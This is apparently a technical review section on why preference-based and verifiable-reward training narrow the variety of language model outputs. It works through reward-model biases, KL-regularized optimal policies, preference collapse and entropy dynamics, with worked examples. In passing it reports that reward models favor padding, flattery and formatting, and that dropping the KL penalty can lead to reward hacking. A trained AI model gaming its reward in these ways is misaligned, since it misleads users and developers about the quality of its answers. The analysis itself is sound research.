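The Bradley–Terry model treats a 75% preference as a shared taste plus noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea using the individual labels from two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even though the researchers left out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

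The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and noted the causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement, then, was not carelessness. The raters wanted different things.

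Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with such raters, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count* if it has unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The ranking follows because, when the loss is lowest, the scores predict each answer's average win rate against its opponents exactly. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied this result to RLHF.

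Suppose 100 raters rank four poems. Fifty-five of them put an odd poem first, a conventional one second and two weak ones last. The other 45 put the conventional poem first, then the weak ones, and the odd poem last. The odd poem beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its average win rate is 55%. The conventional poem loses to the odd one but beats both weak poems 100 to 0, so its average is 82%. It gets the higher reward, although most raters prefer the odd poem. This is the classic complaint about Borda counts, that they favor a bland option nobody minds over a distinctive one that people love or hate.

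The result also depends on which other poems are in the pool. Without the two weak poems, the odd one would come first. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so which answers end up in the pool depends partly on chance.

Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training. In our example, the odd poem would then win all three of its contests and rank first, and the data would not show that 45 raters put it last. Either way, one poem gets the higher reward for everybody. Scores also hide how strongly raters disagree. If raters split evenly between two poems, the poems get equal scores whether nobody cares which is better or two camps feel strongly.

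In practice, reward models give two responses clearly different scores even when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points when they disagreed. Reinforcement learning on such a reward would push the policy towards one side of a disagreement almost as hard as towards an answer everyone prefers.

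Even a perfect average would score one answer at a time, so sixteen copies of one good poem would score as well as sixteen different good poems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that no such score reveals a loss of variety, because each of the repeated answers may be good.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters share a habit which narrows a model's answers even when the reward model and the training algorithm work perfectly. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do this too, their choices contain a *typicality bias*, a preference for conventional text. The paper writes the reward as

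$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness, and the base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. The weight α measures the bias toward typical text, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, where raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. This means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score, instead of 50%.

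That is a modest but clear effect, though some of it may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be easier for a base model to predict. In four other preference datasets, a base model gave the winning answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Those tests didn't control for correctness, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose the winners.

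The bias narrows the target of training as follows. Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The exponential factor is the same for equally useful answers, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 2, squaring these probabilities gives the ratio 36 : 9 : 1, so the new probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%.

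The size of γ depends on the length of the answer, because the researchers fitted α to the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. We therefore have to divide α by the number of tokens. Without that step, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, which would leave almost nothing but the first joke. With it, γ is about 1.3 for jokes of 20 tokens, and the first joke's share rises from 60% to 66%. For answers of 200 tokens, γ is 1.03 and the share rises to only 61%. Typicality bias of the measured size can therefore explain a severe loss of variety in long answers only if the KL penalty is very weak or something else adds to the effect.

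AI judges could make the bias stronger, since a model might come to prefer the kind of text it has learned to write. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier evidence that AI judges overrate predictable text compared with human raters, and test whether training increases this tendency. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. At each stage the model wrote short stories and judged which of two stories by the other family was better. Training made the stories more predictable. Their surprise per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs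 that differed most.

Nearly all of the drop in surprise came during SFT, before any training on preference pairs, so raters' choices in the DPO data can't have caused it. Other repeated patterns also have sources outside the ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a case in which researchers traced one model's many stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

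The trained judges did become more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first, which are less subtle biases than a taste for the typical. When asked which text was more *creative*, Zephyr's SFT judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

### Format and length

People also tend to choose longer answers. In about 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 favored bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favored emojis and links.

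A longer answer may contain more content, so the researchers also built pairs that differed in only one feature, for example by deleting the bold markers from an answer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.8% of the time. One open reward model scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs but the emoji version higher in only 15%. The style a policy converges on may therefore depend on the reward model used to train it.

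Very little data is enough to create such a preference. A reward model trained without any examples containing lists preferred lists 51% of the time, close to chance. Adding pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%. DPO then increased the policy's use of lists and bold text, even when the labels came from the reward model trained without lists.

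*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for the majority of three human judges.

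These two figures come from the rewritten pairs, about 100 per feature, which new judges evaluated, so they don't compare the reward models with the raters who trained them. In the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. The models had learned a real pattern, but for some features their preference was much stronger than people's.

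The −0.12 figure doesn't mean that people dislike long answers, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding. People preferred the padded version 33.7% of the time, and reward models 60.1%. The most likely explanation is that people choose longer answers when the length brings more information, while the reward models learned to reward length itself. After further training that included 1,500 pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled answer lost, reward models preferred the padded version 45.2% of the time. This bias therefore depends at least partly on which pairs the developers collect.

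The way people read may also favor visible features. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they tended to skip the later part of answers. Raters who do this can still notice a numbered list, but they might miss a surprising end to a story.

Reward models may also favor or penalize the styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. The correlation between typicality and reward was only about 0.1 on average, but its absolute value was 0.2 to 0.4 for some of the language models.

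These features affect variety in the same way as typicality does. If two answers are equally good and only one has a list, training makes the one with the list more probable. This happens on many prompts, so the layout becomes uniform, though the content may still vary.

### How far preferences also reward correctness

A preference reward still reflects correctness as well as taste. The preferred reply about the South African president was longer and more cautious, but it was also correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that raters' judgments of an answer's correctness agree almost perfectly with their judgments of its overall quality. A strong reward model trained on such judgments should therefore score a true answer above a false one wherever raters could tell them apart, so it can partly check correctness without an answer key. Training on preference pairs can also improve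 reasoning, as it did for Olmo 3 on AIME, although no rater chose the preferred answers in those pairs.

The near-perfect agreement may be inflated, because people who like an answer may also be readier to believe it, and some errors are hard to spot. More importantly for variety, the overlap is greatest when one answer is right and the other wrong. The HelpSteer estimate suggests that when both answers are correct, a reward model will tend to score the more conventional one higher.

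## The output distribution that each reward asks for

A reward model may give the more conventional of two correct answers only a slightly higher score. How much this reduces variety depends on the training objective, which turns differences in reward into differences in probability. When the objective includes a KL penalty, it has a single best policy, which we can calculate without training anything to see how a reward would affect variety if training worked perfectly.

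### Deriving the best policy

The formula for this policy appeared above as a step towards DPO. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For one prompt, we look for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while adding up to 1. The standard method for such a constraint is to add a term λ(Σπ(*y*) − 1), called a Lagrange multiplier term, and to set the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

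$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for log π(*y*) gives log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities add up to 1 then gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\beta)}$$

The reward *r* multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(*r*/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

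The sum in the denominator cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. If their rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the gap divided by β. A reward of 10 for a correct answer therefore has the same effect as a reward of 1 with a β ten times smaller. The formula assumes a fixed reward scale, but GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, which in effect gives each prompt its own β.

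### Four answers under two rewards

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, of which A, B and C are correct and D is wrong. The base model, which is also the reference model, gives A and D a probability of 40% each, and B and C 10% each. We set β to 0.2.

A checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to D, so the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(5), or about 148. A reward model trained on preferences scores the four answers 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

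| Answer | Base probability | Checker's reward | Best policy | Preference reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| C (correct) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| D (wrong) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.006 |

Both rewards almost eliminate the wrong answer. The checker keeps A, B and C in their original ratio of 4:1:1, while the preference reward makes A about 30 times as likely as B and 80 times as likely as C. The effective number of correct answers, calculated as the exponential of the entropy among them, is 2.4 with the checker and 1.2 with the preference reward.

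Weakening the KL penalty increases this difference.

| β | Correct answers, checker | Effective number, checker | Correct answers, preference | Effective number, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 78% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 2.4 | 99.4% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 2.4 | over 99.99% | 1.03 |

With the checker, lowering β produces more correct answers without reducing the variety among them. With the preference reward, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 improves accuracy only slightly but removes almost all the remaining variety.

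With a KL penalty, the best policy gives every answer some probability, which is why *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee has little practical value. At β = 0.1, the preference reward leaves C with a probability of about 0.06%, so a user would see it about once in 1,600 samples.

### Form and source

The preference reward in this example narrows the answers because it scores some correct answers higher than others, but a preference reward doesn't have to. If a reward model gave 0.8 to A, B and C and −0.2 to D, the gaps between the scores would be the same as with the checker, so the best policy would also be the same. Developers might get close to such a reward by asking raters only whether an answer is acceptable.

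A verifiable reward can also score some correct answers higher than others, as General-Reasoner's does with its length penalty. If the penalty took the full 0.5 from B and C and nothing from A, the best policy would give A 95%, and the effective number of correct answers would be 1.2, just as with the preference reward.

Grading can even increase variety, depending on which answers score highest. If B and C each scored 0.28 more than A, all three would be about equally likely and the effective number would be 3. In the table, the answer that is already the most common gets the highest score, as it would tend to under typicality bias. Reversing the three scores, so that C gets 1.0 and A gets 0.4, raises the effective number from 1.2 to 2.1.

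The advantage of a simple checker thus comes from giving all correct answers the same reward, which preference rewards seldom do.

### What happens without a KL penalty

Many RLVR runs use a weak KL penalty or none. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why the advantage is then no longer guaranteed. Every policy that gives only correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective does not distinguish between one that always writes A and one that uses all three correct answers.

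The *filtered model* is the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In our example, it gives A 67% and B and C 17% each. Dymetman proves that, of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the base model as measured by the KL penalty. He also proves that the best policy approaches the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero. So in theory, even a very small KL penalty is enough to select the filtered model.

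The selection becomes very weak in practice, however. The table compares four policies for our example.

| Policy | Share correct | KL from base model | Objective at β = 0.2 | Objective at β = 0.001 | Objective without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 0 | 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0.6 |
| Always A | 100% | 0.92 | 0.817 | 0.9991 | 1 |
| A, B and C equally | 100% | 0.74 | 0.852 | 0.9993 | 1 |
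| Filtered model | 100% | 0.51 | 0.898 | 0.9995 | 1 |

At β = 0.2, a policy that always writes A scores 0.08 less than the filtered model. At β = 0.001, the value used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it scores 0.0004 less, so a narrow policy would score higher than a varied one if it were right just 0.05 percentage points more often.

In practice, however, *SAGE* (2026) reports that methods that remove, weaken or replace the usual KL penalty can raise pass@*k*, though they often make training unstable and lead to reward hacking or lower pass@1. The gain in pass@*k* may occur because the penalty not only helps preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers the base model already gives, but also keeps down the probability of correct answers it almost never gives. Removing the penalty may help on problems where the second effect matters more.

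Training different base models with the same β also affects them differently. The best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### When the model can't represent the filtered model

The calculations so far assume that the policy can be any distribution over answers. But a language model builds its answers one token at a time, which makes some distributions much harder to learn than others.

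The model only has to learn which token comes next at each point in A to always write A. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to multiply the base probability of each possible next token by the chance that an answer continuing that way will be correct, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For a difficult mathematics problem, this means judging at every point in an unfinished solution how likely it is to end up correct. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple checkers, no model of this kind can match the filtered model exactly.

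A small β then favors the policies that are right most often among those the model can represent, and these tend to be narrow. Dymetman describes this as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee, and illustrates it with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model outputs three-token sequences made of 0s, 1s and 2s. The checker accepts the 9 of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match, and the base model produces an accepted sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot represent the filtered model.

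| β | Most common outputs after training | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 0.2, the policy gives almost no probability to six of the nine accepted sequences. The filtered model gives those six a combined probability of about 49%.

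Some of this loss was unavoidable, because a policy that can't remember the first token can be right every time only if it uses at most three sequences. Dymetman also found the policy of this type that best covers the filtered model's outputs, and it was right only about 39% of the time.

But that limitation doesn't explain the final narrowing from three sequences to one. A policy that wrote 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would be just as accurate as one that always wrote 000 and would stay closer to the base model, so it would have a higher objective. The training procedure didn't find it. Dymetman saw a similar collapse at small β in a policy that *could* represent the filtered model. Starting the training from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

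These last results fit the argument of *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) that a binary reward does not favor a collapsed policy and that collapse comes from the optimization process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward and says a KL penalty only counteracts that goal. This is right when correct answers have different rewards, because without a penalty the best policy is to give only the highest-scoring one. When correct answers have equal rewards, any distribution over them maximizes expected reward.

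Dymetman suggests replacing the usual KL penalty with objectives that aim directly at the filtered model.

### Targets that are narrow from the start

The filtered model can itself be narrow. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that common settings often give the best policy a single *mode*, or cluster of similar answers. In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they conclude that the objective itself causes this collapse, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

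They identify two causes, and both follow from the ratio formula. With a small β, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If rewards are graded and the penalty is very weak, at β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as another that started out equally probable. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes the better answer only 2.7 times as likely.

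The other cause applies when every correct answer gets the same reward, as with a simple checker. An answer that is rare among the base model's correct answers then stays rare, whatever the value of β. If the base model gives its three correct answers in the ratio 98:1:1, so does the filtered model, and the effective number of answers is only 1.1.

The word "collapse" fits the first cause better than the second. When correct answers all earn the same reward, the target distribution has exactly as much variety among them as the base model does, so perfect training would neither add nor remove any. If training with a simple checker reduces the variety among correct answers, this formula can't be the whole explanation.

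GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random whole number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if formatted correctly. They trained with several values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the base model already preferred. The target could explain this collapse only if the base model almost never gave the other number, and it cannot explain a run that ended on 2. So this experiment also suggests that the training process is part of the cause.

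Their remedy is to change the rewards so that the target includes all good answers equally. They call it mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It first sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, *z*. Every good answer then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

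and answers below the threshold keep their old reward. The extra term is larger for rarer answers, by exactly the amount that cancels the reference model's preference. In our example with the checker, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B and C get 1.28. The best policy then gives each of the three about 33%.

On the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, and they were as accurate as ordinary training.

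The results on open-ended questions were less clear. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real user prompts with a reward model, then tested it on creative questions. They built MARA on RLOO, an ordinary algorithm that estimates the expected reward from other answers to the same prompt, much as GRPO does. One version of MARA uses the usual KL penalty, and the other uses *forward KL*, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's.

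| Model | Reward on test questions | Lexical variety (EAD) | Embedding distance | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The rewards in this table come from a second reward model not used in training, so MARA's higher scores are not just the result of exploiting the first one. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25 for each model, so the improvement with the usual KL penalty is within the noise, and the improvement with forward KL is about two standard errors. Embedding distance, the measure closest to variety of meaning, did not improve over ordinary training and stayed below its original level.

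MARA also increased the number of different high-scoring molecules that a chemical model found, for example from 6,569 to 6,834 on one drug-design task. But the number of broadly different molecular structures did not clearly rise. It fell from 67 to 59 on that task and went from 35 to 36 on another, a change within the noise. MARA aims to give every good output equal probability, which is different from giving every kind of good output equal probability.

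Forward KL has a different optimal policy from reverse KL, but under both, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. Switching the direction of the KL penalty therefore does not by itself make rare correct answers common.

### How a majority view approaches 100%

On questions of taste or opinion, varied answers can reflect differences among people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF can nearly eliminate a minority view even when the reward model describes raters' preferences perfectly. They call this *preference collapse*.

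If a share *p* of raters prefers one view to another, putting the Bradley–Terry reward gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) into the ratio formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Setting β = 0.1 raises the odds of the majority's choice to the tenth power. If the reference model expresses both views equally often, the best policy expresses the majority view in the following share of its answers.

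| Raters who prefer the view | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

Without a penalty, a 51% majority is enough to remove the other view completely. This happens even when the reward model captures people's preferences accurately, because the objective is to maximize the average reward, which means always giving the most popular answer.

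A larger β limits this effect but gives the reference model more influence. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a view that the reference model gives only 20% of the time. At β = 1, the best policy gives the majority's view only 37% of the time. If the reference model had given that view 80% of the time, the best policy would give it 90% of the time. The policy matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both views equally often. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with others from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

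Matching the raters is not always desirable, though. If 70% of them recognize the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that matches them would be wrong 30% of the time, so raising the correct answer's share to nearly 100% is an improvement. Xiao and colleagues ask for a match only on questions with no single correct answer. This distinction is hard to apply because the same split among raters produces the same reward gap on both kinds of question.

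As evidence that collapse occurs in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities of the answers in each pair. The reference models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This is limited evidence about opinions. The probability of a whole answer falls rapidly with its length, as they note, so two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities even if they express the same view. To find how much probability a model gives a view, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to express it.

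Xiao and colleagues also derive an objective whose best policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, with a weight of 1. The best policy is then proportional to exp(*r*), so if the reward model prefers one of two answers with 70% probability, the policy chooses that answer over the other 70% of the time. But without a reference model, only the reward keeps the policy from writing nonsense, and there are far more nonsensical strings than sensible ones. OPT-1.3B often failed to write natural sentences when trained this way.

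They therefore kept the KL penalty for text that the reference model considers unlikely and used the entropy bonus for the rest. This reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, however, the closer match did not bring more varied text. The answers became more than twice as long, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

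## How entropy falls during reinforcement learning

A simple checker gives all correct answers the same reward, so with a KL penalty the best policy keeps them in their original proportions. Training often narrows the range of correct answers anyway because of the *policy gradient*, the kind of update that PPO and GRPO both use, and the small number of answers used for each update.

### Two equally correct answers

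A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option, then turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and scaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a policy chooses directly among three answers. A and B are correct and start at 30% and 20%, so they hold 60% and 40% of the probability on correct answers. The third answer is wrong and starts at 50%. Without it, every answer would earn the average reward, and training would not change the probabilities.

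The average reward is 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. Averaged over all the samples the policy might draw, an update with step size η changes each logit by

$$\Delta z(y) = \eta\,\pi(y)\,a(y)$$

where *a* is the advantage. The factor π(*y*) appears because the policy samples likely answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. With η = 1, A's logit rises by 0.15 and B's by only 0.10, although both earned the same reward.

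| Updates | A | B | Wrong answer | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 23.0% | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 63.7% |

B also becomes more common at first, because both correct answers take probability from the wrong one. But A gains faster, and as its lead grows, it gets a bigger share of each update. If we continue in very small steps until 99% of answers are correct, A's share of the correct answers reaches about 83%. B is then at 17%, below where it started.

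This calculation contains no randomness, so the narrowing comes entirely from the expected update. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive a general rule that the expected lead of one correct answer over another grows in proportion to the gap between their probabilities. They also trained a toy policy with three correct answers, small enough to track every probability, and it settled on the answer that was most probable at the start.

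### What sampling noise adds

A real update uses a small group of answers. In a group of eight from our starting policy, A appears 2.4 times on average and B 1.6 times. But in about a quarter of groups, B appears more often than A, and the update then favors B.

Noise matters most when the answers start out equally probable. The expected update would keep them equal, but if one group of samples happens to favor an answer, later expected updates widen the gap. When Lochab and colleagues started their toy policy from equal probabilities, it collapsed onto an arbitrary answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) separates the expected update from the noise mathematically. Averaging over *K* samples divides the variance of the noise by *K*, but any remaining noise can move the policy to a point where the expected change is no longer zero. This may explain why one of GX-Chen and colleagues'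 models started with a preference for 1 but ended up always answering 2.

Rare correct answers are affected most because they are missing from most groups, where they tend to lose probability to the correct answers that do appear. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below 1/*K*, but "hard to reverse" is more accurate, because training still reinforces a rare correct answer whenever the policy samples it.

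### Does maximizing expected reward cause the collapse?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable for any policy trained to maximize expected reward, even with perfect exploration and no noise. The argument rests on a formula for how the ratio between two outcomes changes over training time *t*:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

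Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so a small lead in probability grows. In one experiment, 35 paths through a grid led to one outcome and 7 led to another with the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO reached both outcomes early in training but eventually reached the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would reach it 83% of the time, so the number of paths explains only part of the imbalance.

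The formula is correct for this kind of update and describes our example, but the conclusion is too strong for equally correct answers. Each one's advantage equals the share of answers that are still wrong, so the pressure fades as accuracy approaches 100%. In our example, B still had 17% when accuracy reached 99%.

Contrary to the paper's claim, the result also depends on the algorithm. A *natural* policy gradient corrects for how strongly each logit affects the distribution, so it changes each logit by η*a*, without the factor π. The logits of A and B would then rise by the same amount and the two answers would stay at 60:40, even though the objective would still be expected reward. Developers rarely use this method on language models because it takes a lot of computation. So for equally correct answers, the expected narrowing comes from the objective and the update rule together.

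### The covariance account

For whole language models, researchers usually track the average entropy of the next-token distribution. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how one update changes it at a given point in the text:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\ \pi(v)\,a(v)\big)$$

Here *v* ranges over the possible next tokens. When the tokens the policy already favors also have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy can rise when a rare token has a high advantage or a common one has a low advantage.

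In our three-answer example, the wrong answer is the most common at first, so entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.08 over the first two updates. It then falls, reaching about 0.5 when 99% of answers are correct. Variety among the correct answers shrinks from the first update, even while total entropy is rising.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was largest on easy prompts, where the model's most probable answers were usually right.

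Later papers apply this account to individual tokens. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort updates into four kinds and confirm in training runs whether each kind raises or lowers entropy.

| | Token is already common | Token is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

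Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2026) calculate the size and direction of each token's effect on entropy. They argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because the policy samples common tokens more often. But sampling frequency can't be the whole reason. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. By their formula, reinforcing the common token lowers entropy by 0.10η per unit of advantage, and reinforcing a rare one raises it by 0.40η. The policy samples the common token four times as often as the two rare ones together, so the effects cancel if all three have the same average advantage. Entropy falls on average only if common tokens also have a higher average advantage, which is again a positive covariance between probability and advantage.

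Early in training, the tokens that lower entropy seem to outweigh those that raise it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up the estimated effects of all tokens on entropy at each step, a total they call the *entropy flow*. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, and entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero.

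When Zhang, Fu and colleagues discarded the updates that lower entropy, entropy stayed high but the model received less reward. When they kept only those updates, the model improved quickly at first, but training then became unstable.

### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve linked accuracy *R* to entropy *H* in all their runs:

$$R = b - c\,e^{H}$$

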